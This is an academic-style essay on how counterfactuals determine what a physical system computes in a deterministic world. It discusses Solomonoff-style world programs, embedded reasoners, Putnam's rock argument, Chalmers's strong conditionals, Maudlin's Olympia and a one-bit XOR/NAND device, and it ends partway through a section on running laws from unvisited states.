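# Counterfactuals for Computations in a Deterministic World

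## Deterministic worlds and the question of what would have happened

A counterfactual is a conditional about a hypothetical possibility, usually one that never happened, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit." Philosophers use counterfactuals to analyse causation, knowledge, dispositions and free choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out. Accounts of what it takes for a physical thing to compute also use them. A pocket calculator shows 9 after someone types 3 × 3. On the usual view, it has multiplied only if it would also have shown 10 had the person typed 2 × 5. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also uses the example of 3 × 3 = 9 to argue that one correct result is not enough, because a multiplier must satisfy the whole mapping, including the outputs it would have given to inputs it never received.

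Determinism complicates claims about what the calculator would have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if and only if the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes the way things go from then on. Suppose the calculator is in such a world and nobody ever types 2 × 5 on it. A complete record of what happens there includes the keystrokes 3 × 3 and the result 9, but nothing about 2 × 5. Something other than the record must therefore make it true or false that the calculator would have shown 10 if someone had typed 2 × 5.

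The obvious way to work out what would have happened if someone had typed 2 × 5 is to apply the law of nature to a state in which they do and see what results. One could also change a single variable in a model of the world (an intervention), suppose that a computation had a different result (a logical counterfactual), or use a reasoner's uncertainty about what the computation yields. The choice among these methods matters most for a reasoner that is part of a deterministic world and has to work out which regions of that world run its own algorithm. Theorists have studied such reasoners in an idealised form that makes the problem exact.

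### Hypotheses that are whole worlds

The idealisation goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who described a predictor whose hypotheses are computer programs in 1964. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives a compact version. Each turn, the predictor sees one bit and estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1. Its hypotheses are all the Turing machines (abstract computers) that write bits one after another onto an output tape. The procedure runs as follows.

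1. Fix a universal machine U, meaning one that can run any other machine from a description of it. Give each machine M the weight 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits it takes to specify M to U. A 10-bit machine starts with weight 1/1024, a 20-bit machine with about a millionth.
2. When the nth bit arrives, strike out every machine that wrote a different nth bit or stopped before writing one.
3. Predict a 1 with probability equal to the share of the surviving weight that belongs to machines whose next bit is 1.

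The weights are a version of Ockham's razor. There are 2^N explanations of length N, so any particular long one must have a small weight. No real computer can run the procedure, but Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some computable distribution generates the bits.

Step 2 keeps or eliminates machines based only on their output, regardless of how they produce it. If two machines write the same tape forever, the ratio of their weights never changes.

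A bit-predictor's hypothesis becomes a hypothesis about a world if we read the tape as a record of everything that happens in that world. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) does this with three output symbols: 0, 1 and a comma. The bits before the first comma are the universe's first state, the bits between the first and second commas are its next state, and so on. This assumes that time goes in steps and that each state can be described in a finite number of bits. Some universes are regular, meaning that, given the first state, an algorithm can compute each later state from the one before it. Schmidhuber also remarks in passing, "Different algorithms may compute the same universe."

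That remark raises a problem, which three terms help explain. The *history* of a world is the sequence of states it passes through. A *law* is a function that gives the next state for every possible state, whether or not the world ever visits it. A *world program* is a program with no free inputs that prints the history. A law and a first state determine a history, but a history does not determine a law, because it gives the law's value only at the visited states. A world program need not contain a law. It may apply some function repeatedly, or it may store the states and print them in order.

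In the philosophy of physics, Chen's *Strong Determinism* (2024) counts a theory as deterministic if any two histories it allows that agree at one time agree at all times, and as strongly deterministic if it allows exactly one history. A world program is the computational counterpart of a strongly deterministic theory, since it prints one history and has no settings to vary. Chen points out that both properties are easy to get if a theory can be as complex as we like. One could write a "theory" that lists the positions of all particles at different times, and it would be deterministic by brute force. Or one could take Newtonian gravitation for N particles and add, as a further law, the 6N real numbers that give their exact positions and momenta at some moment. Chen rejects these theories as candidates for laws because they are so complicated, while a Solomonoff-style reasoner still gives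 them a small weight.

### Where the reasoner is in its own hypothesis

In Solomonoff's set-up, the predictor sits outside the machine it predicts. The same is true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of the idea to an agent that acts as well as predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist and compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating them. A physical reasoner, by contrast, is part of the world, so a correct hypothesis about the whole world already includes the reasoner. Some of the states in the history it describes are the reasoner thinking, but nothing labels them as such.

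Even for plain prediction, a reasoner has to find its own location in the world. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, illustrates this with a deliberately silly theory. Writing the natural numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), produces a string that contains every finite string. If a finite string can encode the universe, this one contains a perfect record of the universe, and a tiny program can print it. But the theory predicts nothing until observers know where in the string they are, and specifying that position takes as many bits as writing the universe out. Hutter therefore makes each hypothesis a pair of programs. Program q prints the universe, and program s reads that output and extracts what a particular observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, the rule picks the one with the smallest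 Length(q) + Length(s). For an ordinary universe, specifying a location takes few bits. Hutter estimates 75 bits to single out the Sun among all stars that have ever existed, 3 more for the Earth and 33 for one person among seven billion.

However, s reads only the printed string, so its output would be the same if q were replaced by any other program that prints that string. Hutter uses a video camera to stand in for the observer, which suits this approach because a camera's data stream can be found in the record alone. Finding a *computation* in the history is harder, and it matters to a reasoner that has to act, because its algorithm may be running in more than one place.

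The standard illustration is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two identical copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses are "universes" that contain the agent itself, so that the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Such an agent can treat its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too. This inference relies on correlations in the agent's beliefs, which are strengthened by shorter programs for universes that contain similar agents. The approach handles copies, but it does not provide a way to determine whether a given region of a world program's output is a copy.

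Soares named this as an open problem in 2015, in a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI. Scoring an algorithm on how well it learns the world it lives in requires first specifying which worlds it could live in. Almost no Turing machine will contain a given algorithm, so the natural choice is the set of machines that "embed" it, but Soares had no definition of embedding. Wyeth and Hutter mention a very literal attempt by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the world machine's tape, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be useful.

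An embedded reasoner, one that is part of the world it reasons about, also faces a difficulty because it is smaller than that world. Soares imagines a cut-down Solomonoff predictor that considers only machines below some length that take at most t steps per turn. The predictor needs more than t steps per turn to run them all, so the world that contains it must also take more than t steps and is not among its hypotheses. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. Wyeth and Hutter view favorably a repair that gives both the agent and its possible worlds access to a special "reflective" oracle, which puts them on the same level of computability. The repaired agent still has unlimited computing power, as they note, whereas an embedded reasoner does not.

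### From physical states to a computation

Even if the reasoner picks out a promising region, they still have to relate its physical states, such as voltages or gear positions, to an algorithm's states, such as "register A holds 1". An *implementation map* does this, for example by counting a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Engineers settle the map before they build a device, but nobody has agreed on one for systems that nobody designed. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) stresses that a different map can turn the same physical dynamics into a different computation. In the textbook case, a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high counts as 1 and an OR gate if high counts as 0.

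Given a map, one can translate a stretch of history into a *trace*, the formal states and transitions that a computation goes through on one run. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, uses the word in answering Hilary Putnam, who argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton because one can always map the rock's successive states onto the automaton's. Chalmers replies that this mapping matches at most a trace, which leaves out many of the automaton's possibilities. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) similarly grants that an isolated trajectory leaves the computation underdetermined, but answers that real mechanisms are "organised spaces of possible trajectories".

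This answer works for someone who has a physical device and can reset it to try other inputs, but it works less well when the hypothesis is a world program. A world program outputs an isolated trajectory, so the possible trajectories have to come from somewhere else.

### Conditionals about what never happens

The material conditional of ordinary logic cannot supply these counterfactuals. It is the simplest reading of "if p then q", and the chapter *Conditionals* defines it as true if and only if p is false or q is true. In a world where nobody types 2 × 5, "if someone types 2 × 5, the calculator shows 10" is therefore true, but so is "if someone types 2 × 5, the calculator shows 11". Chalmers makes the same complaint about automata. If the conditionals are material, every condition on an unvisited state holds vacuously, so a rock satisfies the conditions just as the calculator does. Chalmers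 instead wants a "strong conditional", which holds however the system came to be in the state.

Counterfactuals differ from both material conditionals and ordinary indicative conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, given that somebody shot him, while "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. The truth of a counterfactual therefore depends on more than whether its two halves are true, and it is hard to say what else it depends on. In 1947 Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with a match that was never struck. The claim that it would have lit if struck assumes that there was oxygen in the room and that the match was dry. It must not assume that the match stayed unlit, although that is also a fact. Goodman wanted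 to keep only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but he saw that this uses counterfactuals to explain counterfactuals.

The most popular account since then comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Roughly, "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in all the possible worlds where A holds that are closest to the actual one. If A holds in no accessible world, the counterfactual is true by default. This second rule normally hardly matters, but Chen observes that if the laws allow only one history, and only worlds that obey the laws count, then no accessible world differs from the actual one. Every counterfactual with a false antecedent is then vacuously true, so it is true that the calculator would have shown 10 and also true that it would have shown 11. On a simple counterfactual theory of causation, every event would then cause every other.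 Chen leaves open how much sense causation and counterfactuals make in such a world.

So moving from the material conditional to the closest-world account does not help by itself. The closest-world account needs other worlds, which somebody has to supply because a single history contains none.

### The one-bit device

A small example shows what is missing. A device stores one bit, s, and at each step it reads an input bit and updates s based on the input and the old value of s. The bit starts at 0, the inputs are 1, 0, 1, and the history of s is 0, 1, 1, 0. The device runs for only these three steps. Everyone agrees on the implementation map, so Putnam's freedom to relabel states plays no role.

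Each step of the run shows one row of a truth table. Two logic gates, XOR and NAND, fit the rows that occurred. XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and NAND outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1.

| Old s | Input | New s on the run | XOR | NAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | never comes up | 0 | 1 |

There are sixteen possible two-input gates. The three rows that occur rule out fourteen of them, and the remaining two differ only in the row that never occurs.

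Now let the device be the entire world. A world program has no free inputs, so the bits 1, 0, 1 have to be part of the program; they are inputs to the device and fixed data for the world. (The complete state of this world is s together with the input bits still to come. By itself s does not fix what happens next, since a 1 leads to 1 on one occasion and to 0 on another.) At least three programs print the history:

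- The XOR program stores the inputs, starts s at 0, and at each step sets s to the XOR of s and the next input.
- The NAND program is the same except that it uses NAND.
- The list program stores 0, 1, 1, 0 and reads the values of s off the list. It has no gate in it anywhere.

If the history is to include the input bits, all three can print those as well, and nothing changes.

Three world programs produce the same history but imply different answers about what the device computes: XOR, NAND, or nothing beyond playing back a recording. The history contains all the evidence that could ever come from this world, so that evidence can't distinguish between them. *Counterfactual support* is whatever in a hypothesis makes conditionals about unvisited states true or false. The history provides none for the row (0,0).

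The preference for short programs gives some reason to reject the list program on long runs, but it doesn't decide between XOR and NAND. For four bits, the list program may well be the shortest of the three. On a run of a thousand steps, however, it would need a thousand stored values of s on top of the inputs, while a gate's description stays the same length however long the run is. This is another form of Chen's objection to brute-force theories. Which gate is shorter to specify depends on the instructions built into the universal machine, and as Schmidhuber explains, switching universal machines changes program lengths by up to a constant, the length of a compiler. A difference of a few bits between two gates is well within that constant.

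It is also unclear why the length of a program should determine what a device would have done. This question matters only when someone asks what the world computes, not when they predict what will happen, because a prediction can combine the weights of all the programs that print the same history. If a hypothesis about the world consists only of its history, the XOR program and the NAND program express the same hypothesis, and there is no further fact about which of them is right. If the hypothesis includes the code, the code may support counterfactuals, but the reasoner then needs a reason to believe one piece of code over another that prints the same thing.

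With a one-bit gate, a row stays unobserved for long only if the inputs are carefully chosen, but larger algorithms leave rows unobserved without any such selection. An algorithm that reads a megabyte of data has 2^8,000,000 possible inputs, and any history that fits in a universe like ours leaves out nearly all of them. A reasoner looking for its own algorithm will therefore find almost every row of the table unobserved, as (0,0) is in the example.

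### Another state and another output

The question "What if the device had done something else?" can mean two things, and people who discuss embedded reasoners easily confuse them.

A question about what would have happened can be about another *state*. If the device is in fact an XOR gate, we can ask what it would do with s and the input both 0. This changes the circumstances but not the gate, so s would stay 0. The state is an ordinary one that does not occur on this run.

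We can also keep the circumstances fixed and ask about a different *output*, such as what the world would be like if the XOR of 1 and 1 were 1. No arrangement of matter makes this true, because the XOR of 1 and 1 is 0 as a matter of arithmetic. Perhaps the device would have ended with s at 1. Perhaps every other XOR gate in the world would also have output 1 when given two 1s, and then one would need to know where they all are.

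An agent deciding what to do seems to need an answer of the latter kind. Its choice is the output of its algorithm on the input it actually received, and it wants to compare the consequences of different outputs. This is easy for an agent outside its environment, because the environment is a function from actions to outcomes, which can be evaluated on any action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists several obstacles for agents inside the world, one of which is that their environment "is not of type 'function'".

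Wyeth and Hutter's notation shows the difference in type. AIXI's hypotheses have the form ν(e || a), the probability of the observations e when the agent takes the actions a, with a value for every sequence of actions. In the embedded variant that they study, actions and observations sit together in one string x, and the predictor's belief is a weighted sum over hypotheses about the whole string:

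ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(x)

The action is no longer a separate input, so the agent can only consider an action by conditioning on it, which shifts weight towards the hypotheses that made that action likely. The agent then treats its own action as evidence about which world it is in, which is why Wyeth and Hutter link the variant to evidential decision theory, where an agent picks the action it would be best news to learn of. Even this fails with a single deterministic world program, because the program prints one action and every other action has probability zero. Conditioning on any of those other actions means dividing zero by zero.

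The two questions are connected. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player is a copy by stipulation. A reasoner that has only a world program would have to establish this for itself before asking what follows from a different output. To do that, it would need to know what the other player would have done in states that never occur.

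## What an implementation must do in states it never enters

Philosophers disagree about whether unvisited states matter to what a system computes. Chalmers made them part of his definition of implementation to answer Hilary Putnam's argument that a rock runs every finite automaton. Other philosophers reply that parts of a machine that never do anything cannot make a difference to the machine, or at least not to whether it is conscious.

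### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, concerns finite-state automata, which consist of a finite list of formal states and a table that gives the successor of each. In the main version the automata have no inputs or outputs. Putnam never defines implementation, but Chalmers reconstructs the definition Putnam needs. A physical system implements an automaton during a given period if there is a map f from physical states to formal states such that, whenever the system is in a physical state p during that period, this causes it to go into a state q, and the table gives f(q) as the successor of f(p).

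Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He argues that a rock implements it from 12:00 to 12:07.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks reach every ordinary object and leave it slightly different at each moment.
2. Cut the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let r₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to r₇. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
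3. Define a new physical state a as "r₁ or r₃ or r₅ or r₇", and another, b, as "r₂ or r₄ or r₆".
4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock now goes through abababa, which is ABABABA under the map, as the automaton's table requires.
5. The transitions are causal, because someone who knew the laws, the rock's state and everything that later acted on it from outside could deduce that b would follow a.

The same recipe works for any other inputless automaton, with the intervals grouped differently.

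Many readers object that a and b are arbitrary collections rather than real physical states. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He also rejects the complaint that the states change their meaning over time. The clock times only help to pick out regions of the rock's state space, and those regions then stay fixed.

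### The strong conditional

Chalmers objects instead that even the transitions the rock does make are unreliable. If something had jostled the rock at 12:01, it might have entered a total state that is in none of the seven sets. Putnam's step 5 avoids this only by treating the outside influences during the next minute as known in advance. As Chalmers says, that is no more interesting than fixing the next state and then observing that it is fixed.

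The rock also fails on transitions it never makes. Suppose the automaton's table contains C → D and D → E as well as the loop between A and B. Putnam's construction gives no physical state for C, D or E, so it reproduces only a trace. Chalmers therefore revises the definition. The map must cover every formal state, and for *every* transition P → Q in the table, if the system is in a physical state that maps to P, this must cause it to go into one that maps to Q. He reads the "if" as the strong conditional.

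Putnam had anticipated a different objection from counterfactuals. On David Lewis's analysis of causation, a causes b only if b would not have happened without a, and to judge that we have to rank possible worlds by how similar they are to ours. Putnam replied that similarity between worlds is even vaguer than the notion we wanted to explain. Chalmers answers that his conditional needs no ranking, because it covers all situations (or "perhaps most") in which the system is in state p, however much they resemble the actual one. He compares it to gravity, which is a law because it holds under any circumstances, unlike a force that appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

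This removes the similarity ordering, but the word "all" is still somewhat vague. A calculator that falls into a furnace while someone types 2 × 5 will not show 10, and Chalmers leaves open whether to exclude such extraordinary circumstances. A harder problem arises in a deterministic world with a single history. If the strong conditional covers only the situations in that history, it is as vacuous as the material conditional, so it must also cover situations outside that history. Chalmers says the transition must be "lawful", which presupposes a law that also applies to states the world never enters.

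### Clocks, dials and input memories

The requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton, including the strong conditionals. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part with many settings that stays at whichever one it is put to. Most physical systems probably contain both, since even marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

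For example, consider an automaton with the transitions A → B, B → A, C → D, D → E and E → C. Let [i, j] be the physical state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j, and suppose the dial is actually at 1.

- Map [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on to A, B, A and so on. This covers the actual run.
- C has not come up yet, so map [1,2], [2,2], [3,2], [4,2] and so on to C, D, E, C and so on.

If the dial had been at 2, the clock would still have ticked, and the system would have gone from C to D to E. Every conditional in the table is true. The only remaining problem is that the clock's last state has no successor, which Chalmers solves by assuming a clock that never runs out.

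Chalmers concludes that inputless automata are the wrong thing to look for. Each of their states has exactly one successor, so their tables contain only chains that end in loops. A wind-up toy or a videotape of a person's life could go through the same states as the person. He grants that a human life may follow a single path, as fatalists believe, but says the path leaves out how the person would have functioned if things had gone a little differently.

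When a computation takes inputs, each line of the table specifies what happens for a given state and a given input. The clock no longer works as an implementation, because it does the same thing whatever the input is. Regrouping the physical states does not help, because two different combinations of state and input may lead to the same physical state, which would then have to stand for two formal states at once.

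A system that keeps a list of all the inputs it has received, which Chalmers calls an input memory, avoids this clash because different input sequences always leave it in different physical states. Each possible list can be labelled with the formal state the automaton would have reached on those inputs, which makes all the strong conditionals true. A system with an input memory and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has the same input-output dependencies as the system itself. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs zero, and another that works out at length whether its input is prime and then outputs zero. If the first machine also has an input memory and a dial, it implements the second. He finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows from the definition.

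Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* retells Peter Godfrey-Smith's argument that a bucket of water can also satisfy every conditional for a Coke machine. The machine sells a Coke for 15 cents, takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins, and has three formal states, for 0, 5 and 10 cents received so far. Each coin that someone drops into the bucket leaves the water in a new state and produces its own ripples, so the bucket satisfies the conditionals if an output device sorts the ripples in the right way. Schiller proposes to exclude the bucket by adding a rule that two physical states count as the same formal state only if one could swap them without changing how the system behaves afterwards. Two microscopically different "5 cents" states in a real vending machine are interchangeable, but a swap in the bucket would change all the later ripples, and someone would have to rebuild the output device to match.

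The same argument applies to the one-bit device. A notebook that only lists the input bits satisfies all four rows of the XOR table on one map and all four rows of the NAND table on another. The empty list stands for s = 0 on both maps, while the list "0" stands for s = 0 on the XOR map and s = 1 on the NAND map. The strong conditional can distinguish the two gates only if something else has already settled what counts as s = 1.

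### Automata with parts

Chalmers responds with combinatorial-state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and each component has its own rule for its next value. To implement the automaton, a physical system must realise each component in a separate region, and the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of component values. With n components that can each take k values, there are kⁿ combinations, and very few of them occur on any one run.

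This defeats the simple input memory. Suppose a system has three parts in states a, b and c, and each part adds the latest input I to its own record, giving [aI, bI, cI]. The first part's next state then depends only on a and I. In the automaton, the first component's next state will almost certainly depend on the other components too, so replacing b with another value gives a wrong result. The system can avoid this if every part also copies the records of all the others, so that each becomes abcI. But the records then triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could be a false implementation of this kind. To exclude physically impossible ones too, he suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each formal transition, but he does not work this out. He also worries that requiring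 separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves the same variable from place to place.

Combinatorial-state automata are the most useful of these formalisms for a world that takes no inputs. Chalmers applies them to a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, and whose mind receives no input. Many conditionals of the form "if this neuron were in a different state, then..." still hold inside that person's brain. A world program has no free inputs either, but conditionals about a region of that world can likewise concern the combinations of states its parts might have been in.

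### The case against idle parts

Some philosophers think the whole approach emphasizes the wrong thing. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) starts with one of Alan Turing's machines, a wheel that clicks through three positions unless a lever stops it. The wheel's state table branches because its next state depends on the lever. If the lever stays in one position for the whole run, the branches disappear and the wheel follows a single sequence of states. Bishop then applies this to a robot.

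1. Suppose that a robot has an experience of red because it runs a certain program.
2. Its input is fixed throughout. A red square stays in front of its camera, so the robot takes one path through the program.
3. At some branch point on that path, delete a series of transitions that the robot does not take. Nothing that happens inside it changes.
4. Transitions that never occur cannot affect an experience merely by being available.
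5. Repeat the deletion until only a single line of states is left. By step 4, the robot still has its experience of red.
6. But a single line of states is what Putnam's construction finds in any open physical system, so every such system has the experience too.

Bishop considers the conclusion absurd and rejects the supposition in step 1. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is persuasive because each deletion is small. If the experience fades at some point, it fades because someone removed a piece of code that was not going to run.

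Chalmers objected in discussion that the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop replies with a case in which the link between the camera and the memory that holds its image breaks, leaving the memory stuck on a red square. The original robot is then also insensitive to what is in front of it, but its program is the same and reads the same numbers, so its experience should be the same. This reply probably does not meet the objection, because the damaged robot still has all the internal conditionals that the deletions remove. If the memory had held a blue square, the program would have taken another path.

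Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, reaches a similar result by construction. He argues that three claims cannot all be true.

- *Sufficiency*: for any conscious state, there is some program and some tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has that state while it runs.
- *Necessity*: a system can have the conscious state only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
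- *Supervenience*: if two systems go through exactly the same physical activity over a period, they have the same experience, if any, over that period.

Maudlin's argument requires a machine that runs the program with as little activity as possible. He starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, whose tape is a row of water troughs. A full trough is a 1 and an empty one is a 0. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, from Klara.

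1. Note which troughs Klara visits on the chosen run, and rearrange them so that they lie side by side in the order of her visits. If she returns to a trough, put a second trough at the later place and join the two with a pipe.
2. Build an arm that travels along the row once, filling or emptying troughs exactly as Klara would have done on this run. The arm takes no notice of what the troughs contain, so by itself it computes at most a constant function.
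3. At each trough, put a float, already set to the water level that the arm will find there on this run.
4. For each step of the run, add a complete copy of Klara, frozen in the state that she would be in at that step by a block of wood between her gears. Connect the block to the float with a chain. If the water is not at the expected level, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the arm stops, and that copy of Klara carries on from there.

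Olympia now does what the program requires on every tape. On the chosen tape, however, no float moves, no chain pulls, and the copies of Klara stand still while the arm passes. By the sufficiency condition, Olympia has the experience. If someone removes the copies, the arm makes the same motions but computes nothing of interest, so by the necessity condition Olympia has no experience. But the physical activity is the same in both cases, so the difference in experience contradicts supervenience.

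Maudlin then leaves the copies in place and hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each one, where it touches nothing. A released copy would now jam, so the counterfactuals are false and Olympia no longer runs the program. He also imagines the chains rusting over repeated runs until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. Olympia's toothache would then have to stop, although nothing that moves has changed.

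Maudlin uses a pinball table to argue that a difference in counterfactuals need not be a difference in physical activity. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, and a physicist would explain it in the same way. But removing the pins changes where a ball launched differently would go.

### Replies to Maudlin

The earliest replies to Maudlin deny that Olympia is a fair example. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) adds the condition that in a real computation, the input must be an active cause of what the machine does. Olympia's arm fills and empties the troughs whatever is in them, so by this condition she is not computing on this run, and a computational theory does not imply that she is conscious. The condition makes implementation harder to achieve, but it gives no reason to drop the counterfactual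 requirement, since a system could be required to meet both. *Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, weakens the requirement further by no longer demanding the full table. He describes the difficulty as a mismatch between consciousness, which depends on activity, and computation, which depends on structure. He proposes that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the implementing material. Structure that plays no part in those changes is then superfluous, and a system can implement a program running on some inputs without implementing it on all of them. This allows computational episodes to correspond to conscious episodes. A defender of computational theories who accepts this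 proposal can also accept Maudlin's supervenience claim.

One can also deny that consciousness depends only on what happens. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, counts inactive elements as part of that structure. It adds that a silent neuron can carry information, as a zero does in a list of numbers. But it also notes that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed idle. Anyone who thinks experience depends on unrealised possibilities still has to explain how.

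### Being conscious and computing a function

Whether or not these replies succeed, both arguments are about consciousness, and both need the premise that everything relevant to it happens while it occurs, so that idle gears and unexecuted code don't matter. This premise is plausible only for something like consciousness. A toothache happens at a particular time, but a device's computing a particular function is not an event of this kind.

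Maudlin agrees that computation requires the right counterfactuals. His argument depends on this, because otherwise the piece of metal would make no difference. He says that being programmed in a certain way is nothing more than having certain dispositions. *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of the Computational Mind*, notes that he presupposes counterfactual restrictions strong enough to block arguments like Putnam's. His pinball table can illustrate the same point, since a table with the pins missing is a different table even though this ball takes the same path.

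Step 4 of Bishop's argument also fails if we replace "experience" with "computation". Each deletion removes an entry from the program's table, so the robot runs a slightly different program after each one. The first deletion already changes the original program, so there is no later point at which it fades away. Engineers likewise consider a calculator with one bad circuit faulty even before anyone presses the combination of keys that produces a wrong answer.

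Maudlin tries to extend his conclusion to more dispositional properties, such as intelligence. He says Olympia would solve a problem intelligently with the pieces of metal out of the way and stupidly with them in place, though its motions would be the same. This sounds odd because "intelligently" describes how Olympia solves this problem. Which function it computes depends on what it would do with other tapes as well. It gets every tape right without the metal, but jams on most tapes other than this one when the metal is in place.

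Campbell and Yang's *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* defends a simple version of the counterfactual account of computation. A system computes a function f if there is a map M such that, for every possible input state i, the system would reliably end up in the state that M pairs with f(M(i)) if it were put into i. On this account, every deterministic system computes some function, and the solar system computes the laws of motion. Campbell and Yang accept this because they want a notion of computation for theories of the mind, not an analysis of the everyday word. Nobody has to be able to put the system into state i. They give the example of a laptop on a planet where the only intelligent creatures are ants too weak to press its keys, which would have the same dispositions there as here.

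Jack Copeland's rival account, which Campbell and Yang describe, keeps the counterfactual condition and also bans maps made up after the event. The ban excludes Putnam's map, because nobody could write it down before the rock had gone through its states. But if a reasoner's hypothesis is a world's entire history, every map comes after the event in this sense, so the ban would have to become a limit on how complicated or gerrymandered a map may be.

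### The one-bit device without the requirement

If we require only that a system make the right transitions in the states it actually enters, then the one-bit device, under the agreed map, implements both XOR and NAND.

The one-bit device differs from the familiar cases in which one device has two descriptions. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a gate that emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. It is an AND gate if 1 means "above 5 volts" and an OR gate if 1 means "above 2.5 volts". Both descriptions are correct for all four rows, and they are compatible because they map voltages to bits differently. The one-bit device would be both XOR and NAND on the *same* map, even though the two functions give different outputs for the row that never comes up.

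Shagrir also offers a gate that is supposed to compute XOR if voltages above 5 count as 1, and NAND if voltages above 2.5 count as 1, but the full set of conditionals rules it out. With 3 volts on one input and 7 on the other, XOR requires an output above 5 volts and NAND requires one below 2.5. A requirement that covered only the voltages on one run could easily fail to rule out this gate.

Klein's account suggests the milder claim that the device implements both XOR running on the inputs 1, 0, 1 and NAND running on the same inputs, and that these are perhaps two names for one episode. This is consistent, but it gives up the distinction between the gates. That distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the device, since NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit and XOR gates are not.

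The ambiguity also grows quickly with the size of the table. A yes-or-no function of ten bits has 1,024 rows. If a run uses three of them, 2¹⁰²¹ functions fit what happened, and without the requirement the device would implement all of them. A recording would also count as an implementation. A reasoner looking for copies of its own algorithm would have to include a region that only plays back the reasoner's past states, even though the region would play back the same states whatever the algorithm would have done with a different input.

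## Running the same law from another state

Someone who knows both a world's law and its history can tell a device from a recording of it. The law also covers states that the world never visits, so it determines whether the strong conditionals about those states are true or false. Physicists routinely reason this way. To find out how a comet would have moved at a higher speed, they put that speed into the same equations and solve them again.

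Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, writes the requirement as an equation. Let F be the physical law, G the table of the computation and Π the implementation map. The system implements G on a set of states U if, for every state x in U,

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

Running the law and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then applying the table. What this condition implies depends almost entirely on how large U is.

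### Six transitions

We can write the one-bit device's state as (k, s), where k is the number of updates so far. The inputs are always 1, 0, 1, so k determines which inputs remain, and the pair is a complete state. The history is (0,0), (1,1), (2,1), (3,0). Since s could be 0 or 1 at each of k = 0, 1 and 2, a law for this world must specify six transitions, three of which occur in the history.

Each of the three world programs suggests a law. The XOR law sets s to the XOR of s and the current input, and the NAND law does the same with NAND. The list law ignores s and moves to the next value on the list. The table gives the next value of s under each law.

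| State (k, s) | Input | XOR law | NAND law | List law | On the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (2,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| (2,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

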